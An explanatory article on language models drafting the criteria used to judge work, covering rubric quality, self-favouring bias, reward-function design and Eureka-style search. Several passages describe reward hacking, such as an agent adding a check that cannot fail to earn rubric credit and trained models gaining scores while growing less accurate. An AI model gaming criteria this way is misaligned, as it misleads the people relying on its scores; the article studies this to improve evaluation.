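# When AI systems draft the criteria by which outcomes will later be judged

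## What it means for a model to write the criteria

Criteria are the written conditions an outcome must meet to count as a success. Examples include an exam's marking scheme, the tests a piece of software must pass, the delivery terms of a contract, and the rule by which a prediction market pays out. Language models now write many of these criteria. Often a second model then does the work, and a third judges whether the work meets the criteria.

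Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a page of documentation for developers, gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to value the retailer Costco with a discounted cash flow (DCF) model, a spreadsheet that forecasts a company's future cash and converts it into today's money. The request has to include a rubric, a list of criteria that can each be checked separately, such as whether key assumptions are on their own sheet. A user without a rubric can show Claude, Anthropic's model, a good existing spreadsheet, then have it analyse what makes that spreadsheet good and turn the analysis into a rubric. The user can therefore contribute as little as a one-sentence request and an old file. After the agent builds the new spreadsheet, a separate grader that does not share the agent's working context checks it against each criterion and returns the failures for another attempt.

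### Who does what

Judging outcomes by written criteria involves four roles. The principal is the person or body whose aim the criteria should express. The drafter writes the criteria, the performer does the work, and the judge decides whether the work meets them. When the judge is a model, researchers also call it a grader, verifier or evaluator. Any mix of people and machines can fill these roles. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) considers all four pairings of human or model drafter with human or model judge. It dismisses only the pairing of a model drafter with a clinician judge as inefficient, because that uses the expert's time on grading, the less valuable task.

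| Setting | Principal | Drafter | Performer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric training | Developers who want better answers | Language model | Smaller model in training | Language model with the rubric |
| Reward code | Engineer with a task for a robot or game agent | Language model that writes a program | The robot or game agent | The program, when it runs |
| Coding agents | User who wants an application | Planning agent, sometimes with the coding agent | Coding agent | Evaluating agent or test suite |
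| Contracts | The parties | Lawyer, or a model the lawyer uses | The party that owes performance | Court or arbitrator |
| Prediction markets | Exchange and traders | Exchange staff, with an AI that checks the wording | Nobody; events decide | Exchange staff, at Kalshi |

For rubric training, the table follows *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o drafted the criteria, the small model Qwen2.5-7B produced the answers and GPT-4o-mini judged them. Reward code comes from methods such as Text2Reward, which turns a plain-language task description into an executable scoring program (*When LLM Reward Design Fails*, 2026). The coding row resembles a system with separate agents for planning, generation and evaluation, covered in InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026). People still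 do some of the drafting there, as the Anthropic engineer who designed the system first had to develop criteria that made matters of taste gradable. At the prediction-market exchange Kalshi, an employee fills in a template and an AI agent checks the wording for ambiguity, The Paypers reports. A staff member later decides the outcome, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

The settings differ most in how much interpretation comes between the written criteria and the judgment. A court can interpret a badly worded clause according to its purpose, while a reward program runs exactly as written, including any mistakes.

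Once a rubric exists, the choice of judge can matter little. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a frontier model turned exams into rubrics, and judges of different sizes then graded the same answers. Differences between judges accounted for 0.2% of the variance in scores. Without the rubric, scores were inflated and the judges agreed less. But the exams came with official answers, and little else in the rubric mattered, so the results may differ for open-ended work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows experimentally that rubric text alone, without the answer being graded, predicts judges' verdicts. Part of this may simply reflect difficulty, since a demanding criterion fails more often whoever answers.

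### Why people hand over the drafting

Having a model write the criteria is usually cheap. Shah and colleagues had twenty clinicians write rubrics for the notes that an AI system makes of medical visits. An accepted rubric took 17.7 minutes on average, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour, while OpenAI's o3 produced one for about $0.02. This comparison somewhat overstates o3's savings, because the clinicians' time includes validating their rubrics and o3's rubrics did not go through the same validation. More elaborate drafting costs more. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, reports spending $294.97 on Claude Opus 4.8 calls for the rubrics to 144 cases, or about $2.05 each.

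Even so, the cost gap is wide enough to change what people attempt. Gunjal and colleagues built a medical training set of 20,166 examples, each with its own rubric of about 7.5 criteria. Those rubrics would cost close to $600,000 at the clinicians' rate and about $400 at o3's. Using one generic rubric for every question would cost even less, but when they tried that, the trained model did worse because the generic criteria missed what each question required. It would be hard to pay experts to write a separate rubric for this many questions on any realistic budget.

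### The aim and its proxy

Any list of criteria is a proxy for the real aim. The user in the Costco case wants a valuation that would hold up if money depended on it, and the rubric is a stand-in that someone can check. This problem is older than AI. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an updated version of a management classic, Kerr (1995) observed that people and animals find out which activities earn rewards and then do them, or pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". Economists and lawyers study the same problem in contracts, which cannot cover every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares such contracts to reward functions and urges AI researchers to treat misspecification as fundamental rather than as the product of poor engineering.

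A draft can fall short of the aim in two ways, and *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. The first is an omission, where the criteria leave out a requirement that matters to the principal. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers Paris and adds that it lies in Asia, but gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name of the capital. The second is an underspecified criterion, where an answer can satisfy the wording without meeting the intended standard. For example, a criterion required a definition of convergence without specifying what the term means, and a wrong definition passed.

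Reward hacking is scoring well on the criteria without achieving the aim they stand for. It is something a performer does, whereas omission and underspecification are faults in the text, and it requires no intent to cheat. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, describes an agent that set each forecast to the average of the past five years and then added a check that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest past values. An average always falls in that range, so the check could not catch any errors, yet it would earn credit under a criterion that required only built-in checks.

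Reinforcement learning makes such weaknesses more serious. A model produces many answers, a reward function scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Over thousands of rounds, this amounts to a search for whatever raises the score, whether or not the principal wanted it.

Two theoretical results show how optimizing an imperfect criterion can go wrong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true score. If the performer may adopt any pattern of behaviour, including randomized ones, a pair of reward functions meets that standard only when one of them rewards everything equally. This proves that a harmful way to raise the score nearly always exists, but not that training will find it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021),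 in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a principal who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose objective includes only some of them. They give the exact conditions under which endlessly optimizing the included attributes drives the principal's overall utility arbitrarily low. This can happen because improving those attributes uses up resources that the omitted ones needed. Letting the principal revise the objective over time can lead to better outcomes.

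This pattern appears in experiments. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained language models in simple grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. The visible score rose reliably, while the hidden one did not improve and sometimes fell.

### From criteria to a score

Most rubrics yield a single number, the weighted share of criteria met:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

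Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds it met and 0 if not. With equal weights, S is the fraction of criteria met.

Take four criteria adapted from Anthropic's sample DCF rubric, with weights added for illustration.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's finding |
|---|---|---|
| States the assumptions behind the discount rate | 3 | 1 |
| Keeps growth after the forecast period at or below long-run GDP growth | 3 | 1 |
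| Puts key assumptions on a separate sheet | 2 | 1 |
| Shows how the result changes with the main assumptions | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the workbook values a business at $500 million. The company owes $120 million and holds $20 million in cash, so its shares are worth $400 million. The agent skips the adjustment for debt and cash and reports $500 million as the value of the shares, 25% too much. It still scores (3 + 3 + 2 + 2) / 10 = 1, full marks. A correct workbook would also score 1, so the rubric gives the agent no reason to make the adjustment. Anthropic's longer sample has no criterion for this step either, though it only illustrates a format and isn't presented as a professional standard. The error is also easy to overlook. Poeltl and colleagues list the step among the four that a valuation needs, and note that skipping any one of them still produces a reasonable-looking number.

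Adding the missing criterion improves the rubric, but how much depends on the criterion's weight. At a weight of 5, the faulty workbook's score drops to 10/15, or 0.67. At a weight of 1, it drops only to 10/11, or 0.91, which most readers would take for good work.

Average scores can also mislead at the low end. Many of the 129 criteria in MBABench-2.0 concern structure and format, and Poeltl and colleagues estimate that an agent could return the input workbook unchanged and score around 50%. Their main measure is a pass rate, which requires every calculated answer to be right and allows only a few other violations. The best agent passes 16% of tasks. Many agents pass none, which is why they also report the score.

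Some rubrics also list faults to avoid. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), such a criterion has a negative weight, and an answer earns the weight's absolute value when the fault is absent. The drafter has to make each criterion's wording match its sign. Gunjal and colleagues print two model-written rubrics, each with a "pitfall" item weighted −1. The medical item describes a fault, failing to mention the risks of overcorrecting a patient's blood acidity, while the chemistry item describes a virtue, not making a certain false assumption. Any rule that treats the sign the same way in both will score one of them backwards, unless the judge follows the evident intent instead of the wording.

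### Three sources of harm

That slip is an honest gap, meaning that the drafter overlooked something or worded it badly and had nothing to gain from the error. The chemistry rubric contains another. Its question mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a garbling of "emulsifiers", and the drafter copied the word into a criterion worth 4 points, so an answer earns credit for explaining a substance that does not exist. Such gaps seem to be common. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written rubrics with expert-annotated ones on 1,147 pairs of answers and found the models' rubrics considerably worse. An honest gap should distort all performers' scores in much the same way, whether or not they share a maker with the drafter, and it should shrink when the drafter gets better information about the task.

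Criteria may also favour the model that drafted them. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested for this kind of bias in machine translation, mostly from languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. Three models each wrote source texts, and all three translated them. The researchers then took each model's rank on its own test and subtracted its average rank on the other models' tests, so a negative number means the model favoured itself. Claude Opus 4's figure was −0.550 when it both wrote the texts and scored the translations, but −0.093 when an independent metric did the scoring. For GPT-4.1 the figures were −0.294 and −0.239. Most of Claude's advantage therefore came from the judging, while most of GPT-4.1's came from the test itself. *Silencer* (2025) also reports self-bias in model-made benchmarks and traces it to several causes. The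 models in the translation study wrote test material, not criteria, so the size of the effect may not carry over to rubrics. But researchers can use the same design for rubrics by keeping the answers and the judge fixed, changing the drafter, and checking whether each drafter's rubric raises the scores of its own answers.

Harm can also come from someone who exploits the wording once the facts are known. Steptoe, a law firm, points out that every prediction-market contract produces a loser, who has the incentive and opportunity to contest an undefined term when enough money depends on it. Astral Codex Ten quotes the rules of a real market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be out of power, which covered a leader "prevented from fulfilling his duties", and asks whether half an hour stuck in an elevator, and a key meeting missed, would count. Hardly anyone would raise that reading beforehand.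 Evaluators can therefore compare how disinterested readers construe the term before the event with how the parties construe it afterward. If the disinterested readers already disagree, the text was vague and someone took advantage of that. If they agree, and only people with money at stake dissent, the dispute comes from the financial motive. Prediction markets suit such tests because the exchanges publish their rules, as Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* notes.

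A careless judge can make a sound rubric look hackable, so judging errors can distort all of these comparisons. Mahmoud and colleagues separated judging errors from flaws in the rubric. They trained models against one judge, then had three frontier models from different families grade the same answers under the same rubric, so that any difference in score had to come from the judging. They also asked strong judges to compare answers without a rubric. Training against a better judge removed much of the false credit, but judges using the rubric still preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers had improved mainly in completeness and had become less factually correct, relevant and concise, so the remaining fault lay in the rubric.

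## How models draft rubrics, and how good the drafts are

A model can draft a rubric from the user's request alone, or it can first be given material that shows what good work looks like. The extra material usually improves the draft, but someone has to supply it.

| Method | What the model sees | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | The task | None beyond a single call |
| Reference answer | The task and a trusted answer | An expert or a stronger model has to answer first |
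| Good example | A finished piece of similar work | The user needs to own one |
| Contrast | Better and worse answers to a task | Several answers and some way to rank them |
| Recursive splitting | Several answers and a draft rubric | Repeated rounds of grading and redrafting |

### Starting from the request

*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) includes the prompt for a typical procedure, which drafts a rubric in one call to a model. The model identifies the type of task, the form the answer should take and the constraints the user stated. It then outlines what a strong answer would cover and how answers are likely to fail. Finally, it writes four to seven questions about the answer, each of which a judge can check independently.

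Rubrics drafted by models usually read well. *RubricRAG* (2026) describes them as broadly sensible, but generic and under-specified. Retrieving relevant material for the model reduced missed and invented criteria, but could also increase overlap between criteria.

Generic criteria can make models worse at judging answers. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested how often models chose the better of two answers. The pairs came from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and PPE, a large collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

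| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| From the request alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| From the request and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Recursive splitting, best version | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

On JudgeBench, using rubrics written from the request alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 13 points, to below the 50% expected from random guessing. Ties may explain part of this, because the study counts an answer as the winner only if its score is strictly higher, and two decent answers can both satisfy every item on a generic list.

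Zhang and colleagues found a milder effect on RubricBench. GPT-5.1 chose correctly 51.5% of the time without a rubric, 54.6% with rubrics it wrote from the request, and 82.9% with rubrics from human experts. The experts had not seen the answers either, so a lack of sample answers cannot explain that gap. They were better at inferring requirements that the user never stated, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people. The comparison favours the experts somewhat, since two people drafted each rubric and a senior reviewer merged their versions. The benchmark also deliberately includes pairs where the worse answer looks better, for example because it is much longer. Still, giving the models more computation brought sharply diminishing returns.

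### Working from a reference answer

A trusted answer gives the drafter specific facts to put into the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, built their training rubrics from such answers, using GPT-4o to write the medical rubrics and o3-mini to write the scientific ones. They wanted each rubric to draw on expert knowledge, cover several aspects of quality, reflect what matters most and let a judge check every item without outside information. The drafter labelled each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and one version of the method turned these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

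To see what the reference answers added, they trained the same small model with different rubrics and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics by physicians. The model scored 32.0% after training with rubrics written without references, 35.9% with rubrics written from references, and 34.8% with physicians' rubrics. Without a rubric, it scored 23.9% when trained on a judge's direct ratings and 31.7% when the judge compared each answer with the reference. The reference therefore accounts for about 8 points of the 12-point gain from direct ratings to rubrics written from references, and turning it into separate criteria accounts for about 4.

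The choice of drafter mattered too. In a similar comparison without references, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2% and o3-mini's to 32.4%. Switching from o3-mini to GPT-4o therefore raised the score about half as much as giving o3-mini references had.

Gains also varied by domain. Compared with training on a judge's direct 1–10 ratings, the best rubric method brought relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Multiple-choice answers aren't graded on completeness or explanation, which may be why rubrics helped less there. In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of adding up the items. Adding up items with explicit weights was more transparent but could be brittle.

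A rubric made this way depends heavily on its reference. One of the published medical rubrics gives 5 points for recommending about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over four hours, the figure in the reference answer. A response that justified a different safe dose would lose those points. The reference for the published chemistry rubric, by contrast, has too little detail. It is a single sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, so the drafter had to produce the other six criteria largely without it.

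Models also seem poor at predicting mistakes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall items, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that writing useful warnings requires experience of how people and models go wrong. Removing the importance labels the model had assigned raised the score slightly, to 38.8%, so the labels did not help either.

### Learning from examples and contrasts

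Many users have no answer key but do have past work they were happy with. Anthropic recommends that they base their criteria on a known-good example, which it says often works better than writing criteria from scratch, though it gives no data. This advice is for Outcomes, the feature used in the Costco example. Outcomes allows three rounds of grading and revision by default and twenty at most. Anthropic warns that vague criteria produce noisy results because the grader scores each one separately. It recommends criteria like "the file has a price column with numeric values" instead of "the data looks good."

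Criteria this detailed let the grader check work thoroughly. In Nowicki and Bhat's *Outcomes* (2026), an Anthropic tutorial, an agent writes a research brief, and the grader opens every cited web page and checks every quotation.

A single example doesn't show which of its features matter. If the user's old Costco valuation has five years of sales history and blue headings, a model could turn both into requirements. It could also miss a check that the original analyst made but didn't write down. The user has to remove the accidental features and add the missing checks.

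Comparing good work with bad helps here, because a feature that both share cannot explain the difference. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenRubrics, a method for generating rubrics at scale that builds criteria from pairs of answers in which one was preferred. The approach still inherits any bias in the pairs. If the preferred answers are also shorter, the drafter may make brevity a criterion.

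Evidence is mixed on whether showing models contrasting outputs helps them draft criteria. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, asked five models to write criteria and measured the share that matched those in human rubrics. Showing a good and a bad output raised Llama 3.3's share from 73% to 94% but lowered GPT-4o's from 86% to 68%. A lower share isn't necessarily worse, because some unmatched criteria may be sensible additions. The measure also doesn't count omissions, so a model could leave out half of the human criteria and still score 100%.

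Developers can also train a model specifically to write rubrics. *GenRubric* (2026) starts with 180,000 training examples released by another project, RubricHub, and adds negative criteria for explicit, observable errors. It tests the generated rubrics on eight models' answers to 700 questions in healthcare, finance, law and research, checking whether they rank the answers in the same order as expert rubrics do. This is a better test than comparing the rubrics' wording, because in the *RubricRAG* experiments, greater similarity to human rubrics did not reliably lead to better grading.

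### Splitting coarse criteria

The best results in the Meta study came from recursive rubric decomposition, which repeatedly splits criteria that are too easy to satisfy. Shen and colleagues first collect eight answers to the task, four each from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and give them to a model to use in drafting criteria. If more than two answers satisfy a criterion, the model breaks it into narrower ones. It discards new criteria that overlap with existing ones or appear to reward worse answers, and stops after 15 rejections. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

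More criteria help only if they add new information. Suppose that m equally weighted criteria each point towards the better answer with average strength μ, that each has noise of variance σ², and that the noise in any two has correlation ρ. Shen and colleagues show that the chance of choosing the wrong answer is then at most

exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

This bound depends on the number of criteria, m, only through m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ], which acts as the number of independent criteria when the correlation between them is ρ. With no correlation, twenty criteria count as twenty. At a correlation of 0.5, twenty count as only 1.9, barely more than the 1.75 for seven. The full method therefore adjusts the weights so that a group of similar criteria cannot dominate the score. On JudgeBench, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.0% with equal weights to 73.3%.

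The bound also assumes that every criterion favours the better answer on average, which a generated criterion may not do. To guard against this, the method removes criteria that favour answers from the small model Llama 3 8B over GPT-4o's. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this filter can backfire where people prefer caution, brevity or an admission of uncertainty, and recommend turning it off then. When GPT-4o drafts the criteria, the filter might also introduce some bias towards GPT-4o's own answers.

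The method works best with good sample answers. Accuracy fell to 62.3% with answers from GPT-4o alone and to 60.3% with a mix of GPT-4o and Llama 8B. Both figures were still higher than with no rubric, but accuracy was highest with answers from another strong model. The method also takes a lot of computation, because checking 20 criteria against eight answers requires 160 judgments, before any further splitting. If splitting goes too far, the criteria can track stylistic quirks of the eight samples instead of lasting differences in quality.

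The improvement carried over to training. The small model Qwen3-4B scored 77.9% on BiGGen Bench, a test of general assistant skills, before training. It scored 79.2% after training with ordinary rubrics written from sample answers and 82.8% after training with the split rubrics.

### Why consistency is weak evidence of quality

Siro and colleagues' GER-Eval framework separates writing criteria from applying them. Five models wrote criteria for judging chatbot dialogue, responses to instructions, news summaries and biomedical summaries. Each model then used its own criteria to score outputs twice, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without. The two sets of scores matched between 41% and 92% of the time, and more than 60% of the time in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

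Agreement between models depended much more on the kind of text being scored. When several models applied Llama's criteria to dialogue, their reliability coefficients ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, where 1 means perfect agreement. On biomedical summaries, no criterion from Llama or GPT-4o reached 0.2. When models used human-written criteria, their scores also correlated more strongly with human scores for dialogue (0.77 to 0.82) than for biomedical summaries (−0.09 to 0.30).

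GPT-4o's results on the biomedical task show that consistency can be misleading. Its two sets of scores matched 92% of the time, the highest figure in the study, but the correlation between them was only 0.53. This suggests that it gave most summaries the same score, which would make its scores very consistent but almost useless for telling which summaries were good.

Inconsistency is good evidence that something is wrong with a rubric or its judge, but a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Agreement across different models is somewhat better evidence that the judgments are right, since here it was high where the models agreed with people and low where they didn't. That pattern comes from only two tasks, though, and models with similar training can make the same mistakes. Checking whether a rubric measures the right thing requires an outside standard, such as expert ratings or known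 answers.

### Eight ways a rubric can fail

RIFT, short for Rubric Failure Mode Taxonomy, is a more direct way to examine a rubric. Qi and colleagues, mostly at the company Snorkel AI, had three experts annotate 85 rubrics from five collections and revise their categories until no new kinds of failure appeared, which resulted in eight categories. The first three in the table make judgments unreliable, the next two make the rubric measure the wrong things, and the last three make its scores less useful. The percentages are the share of rubrics with each failure.

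| Failure | Example | Human-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | A summary must be "clear and sufficiently detailed" | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | One 10-point item covers clarity, accuracy, completeness, concision and interest | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Ungrounded | Totals for 30 invoices must be correct, but the judge gets no answer key | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | A haiku needs at least five academic citations | 63.2% | 20.0% |
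| Missing criteria | The task sets a length of 200 words and a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Hackable | A recommendation earns full marks for ten pros and ten cons, whatever they are | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| Low signal | A database query earns points for being helpful and having a suitable tone | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Redundant | An essay earns points separately for clear writing, clear prose and being easy to understand | 26.3% | 23.3% |

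Generated rubrics were more often vague or more often combined several requirements in one item, while human-written rubrics were more often too strict or aimed at the wrong goal. Both often left out something important. The percentages appear to come from only 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics. If so, one rubric would shift the human figures by about five points. The two groups also came from different collections with different tasks. The large differences in wording and strictness are probably real, but the difference in how often criteria were missing could easily be due to chance.

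Pairs of annotators agreed 87% of the time when applying these categories, though they agreed least on whether a rubric was misaligned or rigid. Judges disagreed with human preferences more often when using rubrics with more faults, but the correlation was weak, at 0.16. As an automated checker, GPT-5.2 was good at spotting subjective wording, with an F1 score of 0.86 (1 means no false alarms and no misses). It scored 0 on hackable rubrics because it did not correctly identify any.

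An expanded version of the taxonomy adds badly chosen weights as a category. In 10 of 48 human-written rubrics, criteria that a panel rated as less necessary tended to carry more weight. Careful wording would not fix this, because every criterion can be sound even when the least important one carries the most points.

### The case for letting models draft

In the HealthBench experiment, training on rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers produced a slightly better model than training on physicians' rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues treat the two as comparable, but even a tie is impressive, because the test used physicians' rubrics and should have favoured training on rubrics of the same kind. Training on rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers still beat training on direct ratings by 8 points. Rubrics also helped judges of every size agree with human preferences, with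 the largest gains for the small, cheap judges that developers would most like to use.

Rubrics written by human experts are often too rigid and incomplete, and they cost too much for large training sets. If a model writes the first draft, an expert can spend the available time correcting it. Qi and colleagues recommend this division of work, with models providing breadth and experts fixing what is imprecise or misdirected.

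The RubricBench results seem to contradict this, since human rubrics had an advantage of about 27 points there. One likely explanation is that the two experiments use rubrics differently. Training uses thousands of rubrics, so unrelated mistakes can partly cancel out, whereas a choice between two answers depends on a single rubric, and one missing criterion can reverse it. But mistakes that recur across many rubrics don't cancel out, and training can amplify them.

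Most of this evidence also comes from GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now well behind the best models. Newer models may write better rubrics, although GPT-5.1 still trailed the human experts by 28 points on RubricBench. For now, the case for having models draft rubrics is strongest when developers need many rubrics and have good reference answers, and weakest when a single rubric drafted from a short request decides something important.

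### Rewriting a weak criterion

Anthropic's sample rubric for a company valuation contains this criterion:

> Growth rate assumptions are explicitly stated and reasonable

It combines two requirements, so an agent that leaves out its growth rates fails in the same way as one that openly assumes 40% a year. "Reasonable" also has no fixed meaning, and two judges could easily disagree about a rate of 9%. Suppose the company's revenue has grown by an average of 6% a year over the past five fiscal years. A better version would have three criteria:

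1. The "Assumptions" sheet lists a revenue growth rate for every forecast year.
2. Each year's forecast revenue equals the previous year's revenue multiplied by one plus the listed rate.
3. Every listed rate is between 3% and 9%, within three percentage points of the company's five-year average of 6%.

Each criterion is now atomic, meaning that it tests one thing. An agent that assumes 40% growth fails only the third, which shows what to fix. The criteria are also self-contained, because the judge doesn't have to look up the company's past growth. They are checkable, because two judges looking at the same cells should reach the same answer. If the original criterion had a weight of 3, each new one should have a weight of 1. Keeping each at 3 would triple the importance of growth rates in the final score.

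The new version would reject a forecast of 10% even if the company had just announced a major expansion. Allowing any rate that comes with a cited reason would solve that problem, but an agent could then justify almost any rate with a weak citation. A model can draft either version in seconds, but the person relying on the valuation has to decide whether it would be worse to reject a sound forecast or accept a poorly supported one.

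## Criteria written as reward code and software tests

A model can also write criteria as code, as a reward function for reinforcement learning or as tests that run a program and check its output. No judge has to interpret the wording, but a wrong assumption in the code distorts every score.

### How a model writes a reward function

An agent in a grid world might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. If it earns a reward only at the goal, it may wander at random, never earn the reward and so never learn. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a language model reads a description of such a task and writes a Python function. At every step, the function receives the agent's observation, its action and facts such as its position and what it is carrying, and returns a numerical reward. The function can also store information during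 an attempt, so it can give the bonus for picking up the key only once.

Badly chosen bonuses can outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. One function in the study gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so if the goal is worth 1, fifty steps are worth as much as reaching it. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task in about 5% of attempts.

A known safeguard is to give each state s a value Φ(s) for how promising it is, and to pay only for changes in that value:

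F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, an agent that walks in a circle earns no net bonus, because the gains and losses cancel. Bonuses of this form are guaranteed to leave the best strategy unchanged. The model-written functions in the study did not have this form, so they lacked that guarantee.

### The Eureka loop

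Eureka, a 2023 system from Nvidia, replaces a single draft with a search:

1. A language model reads the task description and the simulator's source code, without any reward function that came with it.
2. It writes several candidate reward functions.
3. A fresh agent trains under each candidate.
4. A measure of success scores the trained agents, and Eureka keeps the candidate that produced the best one.
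5. The model reads that score and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, then revises the function.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares such methods and shows one round on a task where a robot presses a button. The model wrote eight reward functions, all of which ran without errors. After a separate agent had trained with each function for a million steps, the best agent succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. Checking that reward code runs therefore reveals little about whether it rewards the right thing.

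Eureka's developers reported that its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. However, people had defined the measure of success in step 4. If F is that measure, the search looks for the model-written reward R that maximizes F(A(R)), where A(R) is the agent trained on R. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) calls the need for people to supply F Eureka's key limitation, since writing F can be hard too.

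Later systems search better but often keep this arrangement. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the drafting among one role that tries new ideas, another that stabilizes good rewards and a third that combines the best ones. Using the same language model, R2E averaged 2.49 and Eureka 1.46 on six simulated robot tasks, on a scale where expert rewards score 1. Eureka's rewards beat the experts' on four of the six tasks. R2E still uses the benchmark's own measure of performance to choose the best rewards.

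### Debugging a reward function

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* treats a bad reward function as a program to debug. Its main experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write rewards for nine grid worlds and four simulated robot tasks. Two faults recurred. One was reward flooding, in which frequent small bonuses outweigh the reward for finishing, as with the agent that walked in circles. The other was code that got the environment wrong, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide learning.

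The diagnostic protocol starts with a short training run (500 attempts in the grid worlds), then applies simple rules to the results to detect likely problems. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggests flooding, while an average reward below 0.1 with a success rate below 10% suggests that the bonuses are too weak. The model receives the warning, the results and its old code, and rewrites the code, for up to three rounds. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded after full training.

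| Task | No added reward | One draft | Diagnosed and revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

Revision helped most on tasks with clear intermediate steps. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agent did better with no added reward at all.

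The diagnosis explains only part of the improvement, because the revision prompt also listed common mistakes to avoid. On KeyCorridor, success fell to 11.5% when the model saw only the numerical results, and recovered to 70.7% when it got the list back without the specific warnings. In a stricter test, the model also had this advice, along with a full description of the environment, when it wrote the first draft. Across three models and two tasks, revision then changed success by between −5.6 and +15.7 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The full description also eliminated the detectable misuse of the environment's commands. Developers should probably improve the initial prompt before they build a revision loop.

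The diagnostic rules can also be wrong. Two of the robot tasks reward fast running and have no point of success, so the software always recorded a success rate of zero. Every productive run therefore looked like flooding, and the model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On one of these tasks, the revised reward led to a score of 525, while an agent with no model-written reward scored 882 when it trained for as many attempts as the whole revision process used.

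### When no human measure picks the winner

Some methods don't use a human measure during the search. RDA, one of the methods compared in *Bird's-Eye View*, shows images of the trained agent to a model that rates how fully the agent completed the task. This works fairly well when success is visible, as when a button has been pressed, but RDA was less consistent on tasks with humanoid robots or robots that assist patients.

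Video ratings by two of the researchers suggest why. Their completion ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks, but only 0.36 for the assistive tasks and 0.26 for the humanoids. Force and speed are hard to judge from video, so a model that sees only images may lack enough evidence to judge these tasks. The researchers recommend giving the model force and speed measurements directly.

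They also built an improved version of RDA, which ranked second overall in their comparison. Only an otherwise identical version that picked rewards using the reward function supplied with each benchmark did better. This is good evidence that a model can often choose rewards well without a human measure. But the researchers had used benchmark scores on four tasks to develop the method, so human measures still shaped it indirectly. It still ranked high when they left those tasks out.

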